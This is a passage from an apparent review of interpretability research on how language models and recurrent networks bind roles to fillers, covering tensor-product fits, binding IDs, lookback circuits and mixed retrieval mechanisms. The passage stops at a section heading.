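In the best scheme, roles were specific to each task and each token's vector described all the tokens so far. In *The spy helped the poet*, the vector at *poet* would contain five role-filler pairs, one for each word. The role of *spy* in that vector combines the position of *spy* (subject noun) with that of *poet* (object noun). With this scheme, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on all six tasks. The model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the rest. Schemes in which each vector described only its own token did worse, which suggests that the vectors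 combine several pairs.

The researchers built a good deal of analysis into these roles by hand. In arithmetic, for example, the role of a digit includes whether it is negative and which operators came before it, so part of the expression's content is in the role. The role vectors also had only 50 entries, and a sentence of eleven words already involves 66 combinations of two positions. The role vectors for those combinations can't all be linearly independent, so the guarantee of exact unbinding does not apply to this fit.

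### Moving an adjective

If a hidden state is a sum of pairs, a researcher should be able to subtract one pair and add another. To change the third letter of Q M Z to U, with left-to-right roles, the edit is

new h = h − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃)

The first term is the network's real state, and the other two are estimated by the fit. The same arithmetic can move a word to another role. In *the clever doctor helped the lawyer*, the researcher subtracts the vector for *clever* as the subject's adjective and adds the vector for *clever* as the object's adjective. The model should then behave as if it had read *the doctor helped the clever lawyer*.

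These edits were nearly perfect in the small networks. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit in GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The detailed results for adjectives cover moves in the opposite direction, from object to subject.

| Edit to GPT-OSS's hidden states | Correct answers after the edit |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
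| Change which function a Python program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

Every later token's vector is also supposed to describe the word, so an edit has to change all of them. When the researchers changed only the vectors at the word's own position, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. So GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly at its own token and to spread information about structure over many tokens, a division that a single bound vector in a VSA doesn't have.

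McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits were only changing word order. In passives and tense changes, edits that followed the sentence's structure typically succeeded at least 94% of the time. Edits that followed only linear order usually failed, although they succeeded 38 to 53% of the time in some sentences with relative clauses. Grammatical roles therefore seem to matter in these tasks, even though they helped little at the full stop.

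### One fit behind four interpretability methods

Zhang and McCoy ask whether the same formula can explain why several common interpretability methods work. They fit it to the final states of small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-digit sequences, and to sentence vectors from six larger models. The 29,645 sentences all follow the template *the [subject] will [verb] the [object]*, with 77 occupations used as subjects and objects, and 5 verbs.

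The fit explained 90 to 94% of the variance between sentences for three embedding models, which are trained to turn a text into one vector, and 64 to 74% for the full stop's vector in three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because they aren't trained to represent a sentence in that vector. The sentences share a single template in which only three words vary, and the formula here has enough dimensions to represent any sum of one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. Apart from fitting errors, the unexplained 26 to 36% must therefore come from ways in which the words affect each other's contribution, which no such sum can express.

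Zhang and McCoy then derived four methods from the fitted parameters.

**Analogies.** If two sentences differ only in whether the subject is *doctor* or *lawyer*, everything else cancels when one subtracts their codes:

h(lawyer) − h(doctor) = W((f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject)

The difference doesn't depend on the verb or object, so adding it to the vector for another sentence about a doctor should give the vector for the matching sentence about a lawyer. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, such differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the formula's prediction. Analogies built from the formula were at least as accurate as those built from three real sentence vectors.

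A linear probe for the subject can be built by approximately inverting W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix. For EmbeddingGemma, another embedding model, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, it identified the subject 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe.

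For the recurrent networks, the inversion meant recovering 4,096 numbers from a state of 256, which is impossible in general. Zhang and McCoy used an approximate inverse that damps unreliable directions, and chose the amount of damping by comparing the results with the known TPRs. They offer no principled explanation of why this works. In one trial where W was in principle invertible, the inverse recovered TPRs from the formula's output but not from the network's real states.

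A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features and rebuilds each hidden state from the few that are active. Zhang and McCoy constructed one with a feature for each word in each role. It explained 92 to 99% of the variance, slightly less than trained autoencoders in most cases.

The language models read a sentence such as *the actor will see the student*, then completed *the student will be seen by the*. Ordinary activation patching needs a second run with a different subject. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated how changing the subject should change the state. Across layers and token positions, the effects of these calculated changes on the answer correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

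So a single set of fitted vectors can replace four methods that researchers usually train or run separately. The derivations show that the methods would succeed if the states were TPRs, but several would also succeed on any code that sums one contribution per word. The sparse autoencoder is a clear example, because it treats each role-filler pair as a separate feature.

### Othello boards

Lee and colleagues looked for shared structure among directions that other researchers had already found in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model learned only to predict legal moves, without being given a description of the board. Linear probes can nevertheless recover from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. This takes three directions per square, or 192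 in total, and these directions alone don't show how the squares relate to each other.

The TPR probe treats squares as roles and their contents as fillers. A learned linear map turns the hidden state into a matrix B, and the score for content c on square s is

score = r_sᵀ B f_c

With 52-dimensional role vectors and 2-dimensional filler vectors, the probe was 99% accurate, the same as the linear probes, but used 56,582 parameters compared with their 98,304.

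Lee and colleagues tested whether generic compression would work as well as the TPR probe by reducing the linear probes to a lower rank. With the same number of parameters as the TPR probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. This favours the role-filler structure, but the probes were compressed after training, and probes trained at the lower rank might have done better.

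The square vectors give more direct evidence. About 60% of their nearest neighbours were vectors for adjacent squares on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% with sums of random vectors for the same boards in place of OthelloGPT's states, and 3% for a probe trained on randomly coloured boards. The probe's design and the statistics of the game therefore account for some, but not most, of the geometry.

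Editing a square's contents through the TPR probe changed the predicted moves as intended, with almost no errors. Editing through the linear probes did too, so this result doesn't favour one description over the other. When the role vectors have 64 entries, one per square, the TPR probe is the linear probes written in another form. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or uses separate components for squares and colours.

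### One feature for each pair

In the main rival account, a model has one unanalysed feature for each role-filler pair. The code for *cats chase dogs* would be the sum of three vectors, for cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object. This distinguishes the sentence from *dogs chase cats* without any binding. The vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object could be as dissimilar as those for two random symbols in a VSA.

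McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy both object that a model would need far too many features to cover every word in every position. The objection is weak for the test sentences, where 159 features are enough. Even the features for a full vocabulary may fit, since a hidden state has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Learning them is a bigger problem, because what the model learned about *cats* as a subject would not carry over to *cats* as an object.

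A good fit alone can't show whether hidden states combine separate roles and fillers or use an atomic feature for each pair. When the filler vectors and the role vectors have enough dimensions to be linearly independent, W can map each pair to any vector, so the formula can imitate atomic features exactly. This was possible in several of these experiments. Zhang and McCoy used filler vectors with at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and role vectors with 4 dimensions for 3 roles. The formula was similarly flexible in McCoy and colleagues' experiments on simple sentences and noun lists. They acknowledge that DISCOVER can find an atomic solution, and they designed a further test to rule that out.

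The test leaves certain pairs out of the fit. For example, the data used for fitting might include the letter C in every position but the third, and other letters in the third position. The fitted model must then produce a vector for a list with C third. If the network gave each pair an unrelated vector, the data would contain no information about the vector for this pair. McCoy and colleagues compare the results with a generous baseline, a guesser who knows which letters are left over and which positions are empty. If a list has n unseen pairs, the guesser can do no better than place the letters at random, and will be right 1/n! of the time, or one time in six for three pairs.

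For lists with several unseen pairs, DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline in every small network except the transformer that interleaves letters, though some results varied widely between copies. It also clearly beat the baseline for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic. As a check, the researchers built artificial codes whose structure they knew. DISCOVER extended to new pairs only when the code combined roles and fillers systematically.

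Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller version of this test. For digit sequences with at least one unseen pair, the fitted vectors gave the right output 94% of the time on average, but only 82% of the time for the GRU that copies. By McCoy and colleagues' standard this is weak evidence, because most such sequences have only one unseen pair, which the guesser could always place by elimination. Zhang and McCoy's sentence results are more useful. When they left certain nouns out of the subject or object role, the variance explained in the embedding models fell only from 97% to 95%.

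These results are strong evidence against purely atomic features, at least where the test succeeded, though McCoy and colleagues add that a model might also have atomic features. The test withheld some pairs from the fit, but the networks had trained on all of them. The results therefore show that the networks encode familiar pairs in a regular way, but don't show whether they could encode a new one.

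McCoy and colleagues illustrate the gap with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a table. Its vectors satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen. But if the training text had never contained *queen*, the table would have no suitable entry for it, however regular the other vectors were. They raise the point because earlier studies found that networks often fail with familiar words in new positions, such as a noun that had appeared only as a subject. A VSA can't have this problem, because its binding operator gives a code for any pair of vectors, seen or unseen.

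### Networks that store order by magnitude

Networks that do not give each position its own directions are another problem for this view. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. They argued against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode every concept as a direction.

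The researchers tested three accounts of the final state by trying to replace individual tokens in it. In the first, each position has its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. In the second, each pair of adjacent tokens has its own subspace. In the third, all positions share the same directions but differ in scale. To change a token under this last account, the researchers added to the state the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the position. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

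| Size of the GRU's state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each adjacent pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Different scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they must have stored the order, yet neither kind of subspace worked for them. Their gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state, gradually closed over the sequence, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because one has to peel off the larger layers to reach the smaller ones.

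Zhang and McCoy reply that a TPR can describe such codes because it does not require each concept to have a single direction. They cite their own GRUs and LSTMs, a related kind of recurrent network. In the GRU that reverses sequences, a linear probe identified the first digit only 59% of the time, but the decoder gave the right answer in over 99.9% of cases when given vectors from the fitted TPR.

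The reply is correct about the formula, but it gives up the linear unbinding that normally comes with a TPR and that the VSA vocabulary implies. Decimal notation is a simple example of an onion code. The number 3.17 is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01, which is a TPR whose fillers are the digits and whose roles are the place values 1, 0.1 and 0.01. But these roles are all multiples of one another, so no unbinding vector can isolate the middle digit. To find it, one must first identify the 3 and subtract it. Zhang and McCoy's results for the reversing GRU follow the same pattern, since the probe they built by unbinding found the first digit only 57% of the time.

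Nobody seems to have fitted a TPR to the onion networks. The nearest case is McCoy and colleagues' letter GRUs, which also had states of 64 entries. A TPR with bidirectional roles fitted those GRUs with over 99% accuracy, but their lists had at most six letters.

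## The view that binding is a task, solved with tags and attention

Most researchers who trace circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour, use "binding" to name the task of keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. How a model does this is a question for experiments. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) set the pattern for this work. In their account, binding arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more objects of the same kind.

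They proposed that a model tags an entity and its attribute with matching vectors, called a binding ID. When asked about the entity, the model finds the attribute with the matching tag. Later researchers still treated binding as the same task but revised this explanation several times.

### The capitals task

In the main test prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer *Bangkok*, a model has to recall Thailand's capital from training and connect Bob with Thailand. Only the prompt contains that connection, so it must be in the vectors the model computes from the prompt rather than in its weights.

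Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract ID that doesn't depend on the names or countries. The vectors at *Alice* and *France* both include ID 0, and the vectors at *Bob* and *Thailand* both include ID 1. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with ID 1. They used activation patching to test two consequences of this idea on LLaMA 30B.

One consequence is factorizability, meaning that everything the model later uses about a country sits at that country's own token. Replacing the vectors at *France* with those at *Italy* from another prompt should therefore make the model put Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok. Such patches had the predicted effect, even though Feng and Steinhardt froze the vectors at the other names and countries so that the change couldn't spread before the question. When they replaced both a name and its country,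 the model answered correctly about the new name but gave all the candidates roughly equal probability when asked about the old one.

The other consequence of matching IDs is position independence, meaning that it shouldn't matter where in the prompt the vectors appear to be. LLaMA encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside each attention layer, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers. Moving the countries had a small effect, because whichever country seemed to come later became more likely, whomever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

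### Swapping the tags

The next hypothesis is that the model attaches an ID by simple addition, which in VSA terms is bundling rather than binding:

vector at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Nobody can observe b(0) or b(1) separately, but their difference is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the first name and those at the second name over 500 prompts, so that the particular names cancelled out, and then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the vector at *Alice* and subtracting it from the vector at *Bob* should exchange their tags. The same procedure works for the countries.

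| Tags exchanged | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. If the edit had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed between the two cities, with an accuracy of about 0.5. Exchanging both sets of tags made them match again, and the model went back to giving the right answers.

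The tags also seem to come from a continuous region of the model's vector space. Weighted sums of known ID vectors usually worked as new IDs, even with negative weights, as long as the two pairs received IDs that were far enough apart. When the IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the model can confuse neighbouring IDs.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a signature of them even in networks without attention. Feng and Steinhardt also showed that IDs carry over between tasks. They erased the IDs in a capitals prompt with three pairs and put in replacements. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from other capitals prompts, 0.80 with IDs from sentences about people's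 favourite fruits, 0.71 with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes, and 0.31 with random directions, where chance is 0.33.

### Direct binding, and what the word leaves open

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism on one task. The prompt assigned letters to two labels, such as *C: Negative* and *A: Positive*, and then showed a film review, which the model had to classify by letter. LLaMA 30B couldn't do this, so they used Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions. When they copied the vectors for the *ative* in *Negative* and the space after it between two prompts with the letters swapped, the answers almost completely reversed. If the model used binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, because those vectors would contain only the word and its ID, which are the same in both prompts. The model had apparently stored the letter and its meaning together in those vectors,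 which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

Feng and Steinhardt could call both mechanisms binding because they use the word for the task. A VSA designer would not count adding matching tags to separate vectors as binding. Feng and Steinhardt's usage doesn't commit them to a single operator that works for every pair, an inverse, a capacity formula, a cleanup memory, or even one mechanism per model.

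The entity and its attribute also don't have to end up in one place. *Alice* comes before *France* in the prompt, and attention reaches only earlier text, so the vector at *Alice* can't contain the country. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the general version of this argument and adds that the earlier vector can still hold an address, which a later vector pairs with the value. So if a probe doesn't find *France* at *Alice*, that isn't evidence against *Alice* playing a part in the retrieval.

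Researchers find the word "binding" useful because it picks out one skill that many kinds of reasoning share, which they can study with short prompts and known answers. Feng and Steinhardt hope to break reasoning into such primitive skills, and they checked that this one contributes to others. In a harder version of the capitals task, the model had to work out where a person lives and then find the favourite colour of whoever lives in that city. LLaMA 65B was right 73% and 79% of the time for the two people. Swapping one set of tags cut accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both restored it to 71% and 77%.

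The word also suggests interventions. If a model keeps pairs together, a researcher should be able to re-pair them, and each theory of the mechanism predicts which wrong answer the model will then give. But "binding" in this sense explains nothing by itself, because any model that reliably answers the capitals question must be binding. The explanation has to come from what researchers learn about the tags.

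### Tags that count

Feng and Steinhardt's IDs are abstract labels. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) investigated what these IDs contain, using prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors at the box labels. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction corresponded to the order in which the boxes appeared. Moving the vector at *Z* one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contains the stone, and further steps made it name later items. The edits sometimes skipped or repeated an item, and Dai and colleagues attributed this to each place in the order covering a range of values.

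They call these tags ordering IDs. An ordering ID records an item's place in the order of appearance, whether or not the text relates the item to anything else. In these prompts the first object goes with the first box and the second with the second, so a model that only counts boxes and objects gives each pair matching tags.

This can be consistent with position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt changed only the positions that the attention layers used after the model had computed its vectors. A count already stored in a vector would survive that change. Dai and colleagues also built prompts to separate order from token position, for example by adding filler words or by putting boxes with different places in the order at the same token position.

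The questions seem to use the same count. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as *Alice eats the apple* and *Bob eats the pear*, and measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou averaged this change over many lists to get an "ordinal vector", then added ordinal vectors to questions about new lists of four facts with new names and foods. If the model counts facts, the vector for moving from the first to the second should make it answer with the second fact of the new list. These edits made the model answer with the intended fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, while random vectors of the same length almost never did. The rates were 92 to 97% when Zhou instead used the model's own vector for the intended question, so a shared count explains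 most of what happens in Qwen but much less in Llama.

Another of Zhou's tests distinguishes the order of facts from the order of names. In *Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear*, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When a question was about someone in Carol's position, its vector was closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the one for the third in at least 96% of cases in all three models.

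One number cannot identify an attribute when each entity has several. For example, a text might give the places where a table was made and designed, then the same for a brush. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B encode two counts, one for the entity and one for the relation. The vectors at the attributes form a rough grid when projected onto a suitable plane, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. Shifting a vector along one axis of the grid made the model more likely to choose the attribute in the next cell. Disturbing the vectors within this plane sharply reduced accuracy, while similar disturbances in random directions had little effect.

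### Lookbacks

The model still has to get from matching tags to a word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole path in Llama 3 70B, using short stories about two characters who can't see each other's actions. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

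They describe each step as a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of the same piece of information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, it brings the payload forward. The model needs two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla:

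1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at *Carla* and at her container hold ordering IDs for "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at *coffee* holds copies of both IDs, along with its own ordering ID, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and her container, so copies of their IDs reach the last token of the prompt. They match the copies at *coffee*, and attention brings back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
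4. Between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses "second drink" as a pointer to find the word *coffee*. This is the answer lookback.

The most telling evidence comes from a patch predicted to produce an answer that is correct for neither prompt. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one. If the vector contained the answer, the model should output *tea*. If it contained only the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output *beer*. Copying at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently gave *beer*, and copying after layer 56 gave *tea*. The vector at the last token therefore holds the pointer before it holds the answer.

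A further test used stories with a sentence such as *Bob can observe Carla's actions*, which changes what Bob should know. Patching that sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did. This result is expected if a pointer and an address have to match. The stories had only two characters, so the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the payload was.

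Lookbacks resemble Dhayalkar's account of attention, in which a query selects a stored role and returns its filler. But in a lookback the query matches an order number, where Dhayalkar expected a role such as subject or premise. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn this arrangement because it processes the story before the question, so it helps to store addresses beside information that may be useful and fetch the information later. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, have since located binding features in small subspaces of the queries and keys of individual heads.

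### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Most of the early experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. Their running example is *Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie*, followed by the question *Who loves pie?* A model could find Ann in three ways:

- **Positional:** it works out that *pie* is in the second clause, and returns the person in the second clause.
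- **Lexical:** it looks for the person whose vector contains a copy of *pie*.
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer to Ann herself, which it obtained earlier by way of *pie*.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when word order rules out lexical retrieval. The model computes the vector at *Ann* before it reaches *pie*, so that vector can't contain the copy of *pie* that lexical retrieval would need for this question. Lexical retrieval is possible for *What does Ann love?*, because the vector at *pie* can contain a copy of *Ann*.

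To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers again copied the last token's vector from one prompt into another, just before the layers that fetch the answer. The receiving prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

| What the model takes from the copied vector | Answer in the receiving prompt |
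|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | jam |
| "Whatever goes with Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| "The item *pie*" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

With twenty groups, the positional answer dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from groups near the predicted position, so the model seems to represent position imprecisely there. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise, and the model relied on them where the positional signal was weak. This pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, and two of them were tested on all ten.

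*Pie* in the table could also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. They therefore repeated the test with an answer, *cod*, that did not occur in the receiving prompt. A pointer would have nothing to point to there, and the model did not output *cod*. It did output *cod* when they copied the vector from one layer later.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the score of the item in group i:

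score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if not. The weights w_L and w_R vary with l and r. When the formula was fitted to Gemma 2 2B on one task, its probabilities agreed with the model's at an average of 95%. This agreement is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, so it should not be read as an accuracy.

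A purely positional formula that put all its probability on group p scored 44%, worse than the 50% for giving all twenty groups the same probability. Most of that failure comes from assuming a sharp position, since a positional formula with the bell curve scored between 69% and 84%, depending on which item the question asked for. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for the rest, and each matters where the argument from word order predicts. When the question asked for the first item in a group, removing the reflexive term cut agreement from 95% to 69%, while removing the lexical term made almost no difference. When it asked for the last item, removing the lexical term cut agreement from 94% to 75%, and removing the reflexive term made almost no difference.

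Zhou attributes the blur to the vectors for list positions, which lie closer together in the middle of a list, so a small error there is more likely to lead to the wrong fact. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

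The mixture varies between models. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of test on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. In each of the 13 models that apply the same rotary position encoding in every layer, the positional mechanism had the largest share. In the other nine, which vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some, the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in a small Gemma 4 model.

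These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models trained with the same settings. Alternating layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that attend to the whole text did not lower the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones. Also removing position encoding from the whole-text layers cut the ratio from 0.40 to 0.14, and from 0.27 to 0.13 after further training on longer texts. Training data can have a similar effect. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position, but those also trained on images mostly matched content, even when tested in text.

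Researchers don't yet agree on which models rely most on position. Llama 3.1 8B relied on it more than any Gemma 3 model in Enouen and Galhotra's tests, but Zhou's ordinal vectors worked better in Gemma 3 4B than in Llama. List length may explain the difference, since Zhou used four facts and Enouen and Galhotra used twenty groups.

### When the pairs change

In all these tests, the pairs don't change after the text states them. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied stories in which someone puts objects into boxes, removes them or moves them. A model could update its record of every box as it reads, or work out the contents of one box after reading the question. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama 13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were nearly 90% accurate,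 against chance of about 50%. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, against chance of about 12%. Probing for each object's box at the full stop after the last change worked no better.

OthelloGPT's hidden states, by contrast, represent the contents of all 64 squares. Tang and colleagues suggest that their models need a running record less because the text names every object the answer could contain. An Othello transcript lists only the squares where players place pieces, so the model has to compute which other pieces change colour.

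They also found that removal works through a crude tag, which marks the object as removed but does not, in practice, tie the removal to a particular box. This predicts mistakes when the text removes an object from a box it isn't in. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, Box 3 should still contain the hat, but CodeLlama 13B left it out 84% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49% of the time. Erasing the tag from the vector at *hat* brought the hat back in about 60% of these cases.

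Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, asked the same question about swaps. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit and Box S the sock, and the text then swaps the two items. The model could re-pair R with the sock as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and change only the lookup. In the second case, if R has ID 0 and S has ID 1, a question about R would start from ID 0, the swap would change this to ID 1, and the model would fetch the sock, which has had ID 1 from the start.

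The evidence favours the second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through either box label. Information about the boxes travelled through the sentence about the swap. Patching the full stop after that sentence affected the answer about only one box. If the full stop had held a complete updated record, patching it should have affected all three answers.

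Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible, using path patching, which replaces only the signal that passes from one component to another. When they replaced the outputs of all but 38 of Gemma 2 9B's 672 heads with averages, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time. The full model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about chance for three objects. Similar circuits of 40 to 83 heads in three other models scored between 71% and 91%. Within the Gemma 2 9B circuit, one group of heads seems to hold the pointer. Making these heads attend as they would in a prompt that called for the other box strongly shifted the output toward the object in that box. The same edit from a prompt with different objects barely shifted the output toward the new object, so these heads carry the location of the answer rather than the answer itself.

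If these heads compare IDs, changing the ID in the query should redirect their attention, and so should swapping the IDs in the keys. Doing both should have no effect, just as swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers in the capitals task. The table shows the average change in the log ratio of attention to the other pair over attention to the original pair, so positive values mean that attention moved to the other pair.

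| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the theory predicts. Oh and Demberg see a weaker version of the same pattern in Gemma 3 12B, but changing the query there made the heads switch to the other pair in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction. In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention and changing the query did little, so the two edits did not cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that all four models rebind at retrieval but that the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in their keys. But they assume that each ID corresponds to a fixed direction, so they would underestimate the role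 of the queries if Llama encodes IDs there in some other way.

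## Whether trained models have a binding operation with an inverse

Feng and Steinhardt describe binding IDs as vectors that a model joins to names and countries "by simple addition". In a VSA, addition is bundling, which cannot preserve how items are paired. The binding IDs can therefore identify which name goes with which country only as long as the model doesn't add the resulting vectors together.

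### Adding up tagged vectors

Take the green square and the blue circle again, and suppose that a model marks the first pair with id₁ and the second with id₂. The sum of the four tagged vectors is

(green + id₁) + (square + id₁) + (blue + id₂) + (circle + id₂)

If the square is blue and the circle green, the sum is

(blue + id₁) + (square + id₁) + (green + id₂) + (circle + id₂)

A green square with a blue circle and a blue square with a green circle both sum to green + blue + square + circle + 2id₁ + 2id₂. The tags id₁ and id₂ don't distinguish the two scenes, so no operation can recover the pairs from the sum.

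This derivation doesn't come from the work on binding IDs, but it needs only Feng and Steinhardt's formula and the rules of addition. It also holds for their full version, in which entities and attributes have different tag vectors, because each tag still appears once in each sum. Kleyko and colleagues conclude that binding must not be associative with respect to addition, because addition always loses grouping in this way.

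Multiplying each item by its tag would solve the problem. With random ±1 vectors and the elementwise product, the scene becomes

green ∘ id₁ + square ∘ id₁ + blue ∘ id₂ + circle ∘ id₂

The swapped scene now has a different vector, whose cosine with this one is about 0.5 because they share two of their four terms. Multiplying the sum by id₁ gives green + square plus crosstalk. The result has a cosine of about 0.5 with *green* and about 0 with *blue*.

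A model with additive tags doesn't need multiplication because it keeps a separate vector at each token. The vector at *green* includes id₁, the vector at *blue* includes id₂, and which tag is at which token determines the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt could reverse the answers by exchanging tags because they edited those vectors one at a time. The direct binding they found in the film review task doesn't require a product either. Each vector there had to hold only one letter and one meaning, so a sum of the two would be enough.

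"Binding" is a reasonable name for the task these tags solve. But a reader who takes the word in the VSA sense would expect to recover a sentence's pairs from the sum of its vectors, and there is no reason to expect this of additive tags.

### Where a transformer multiplies

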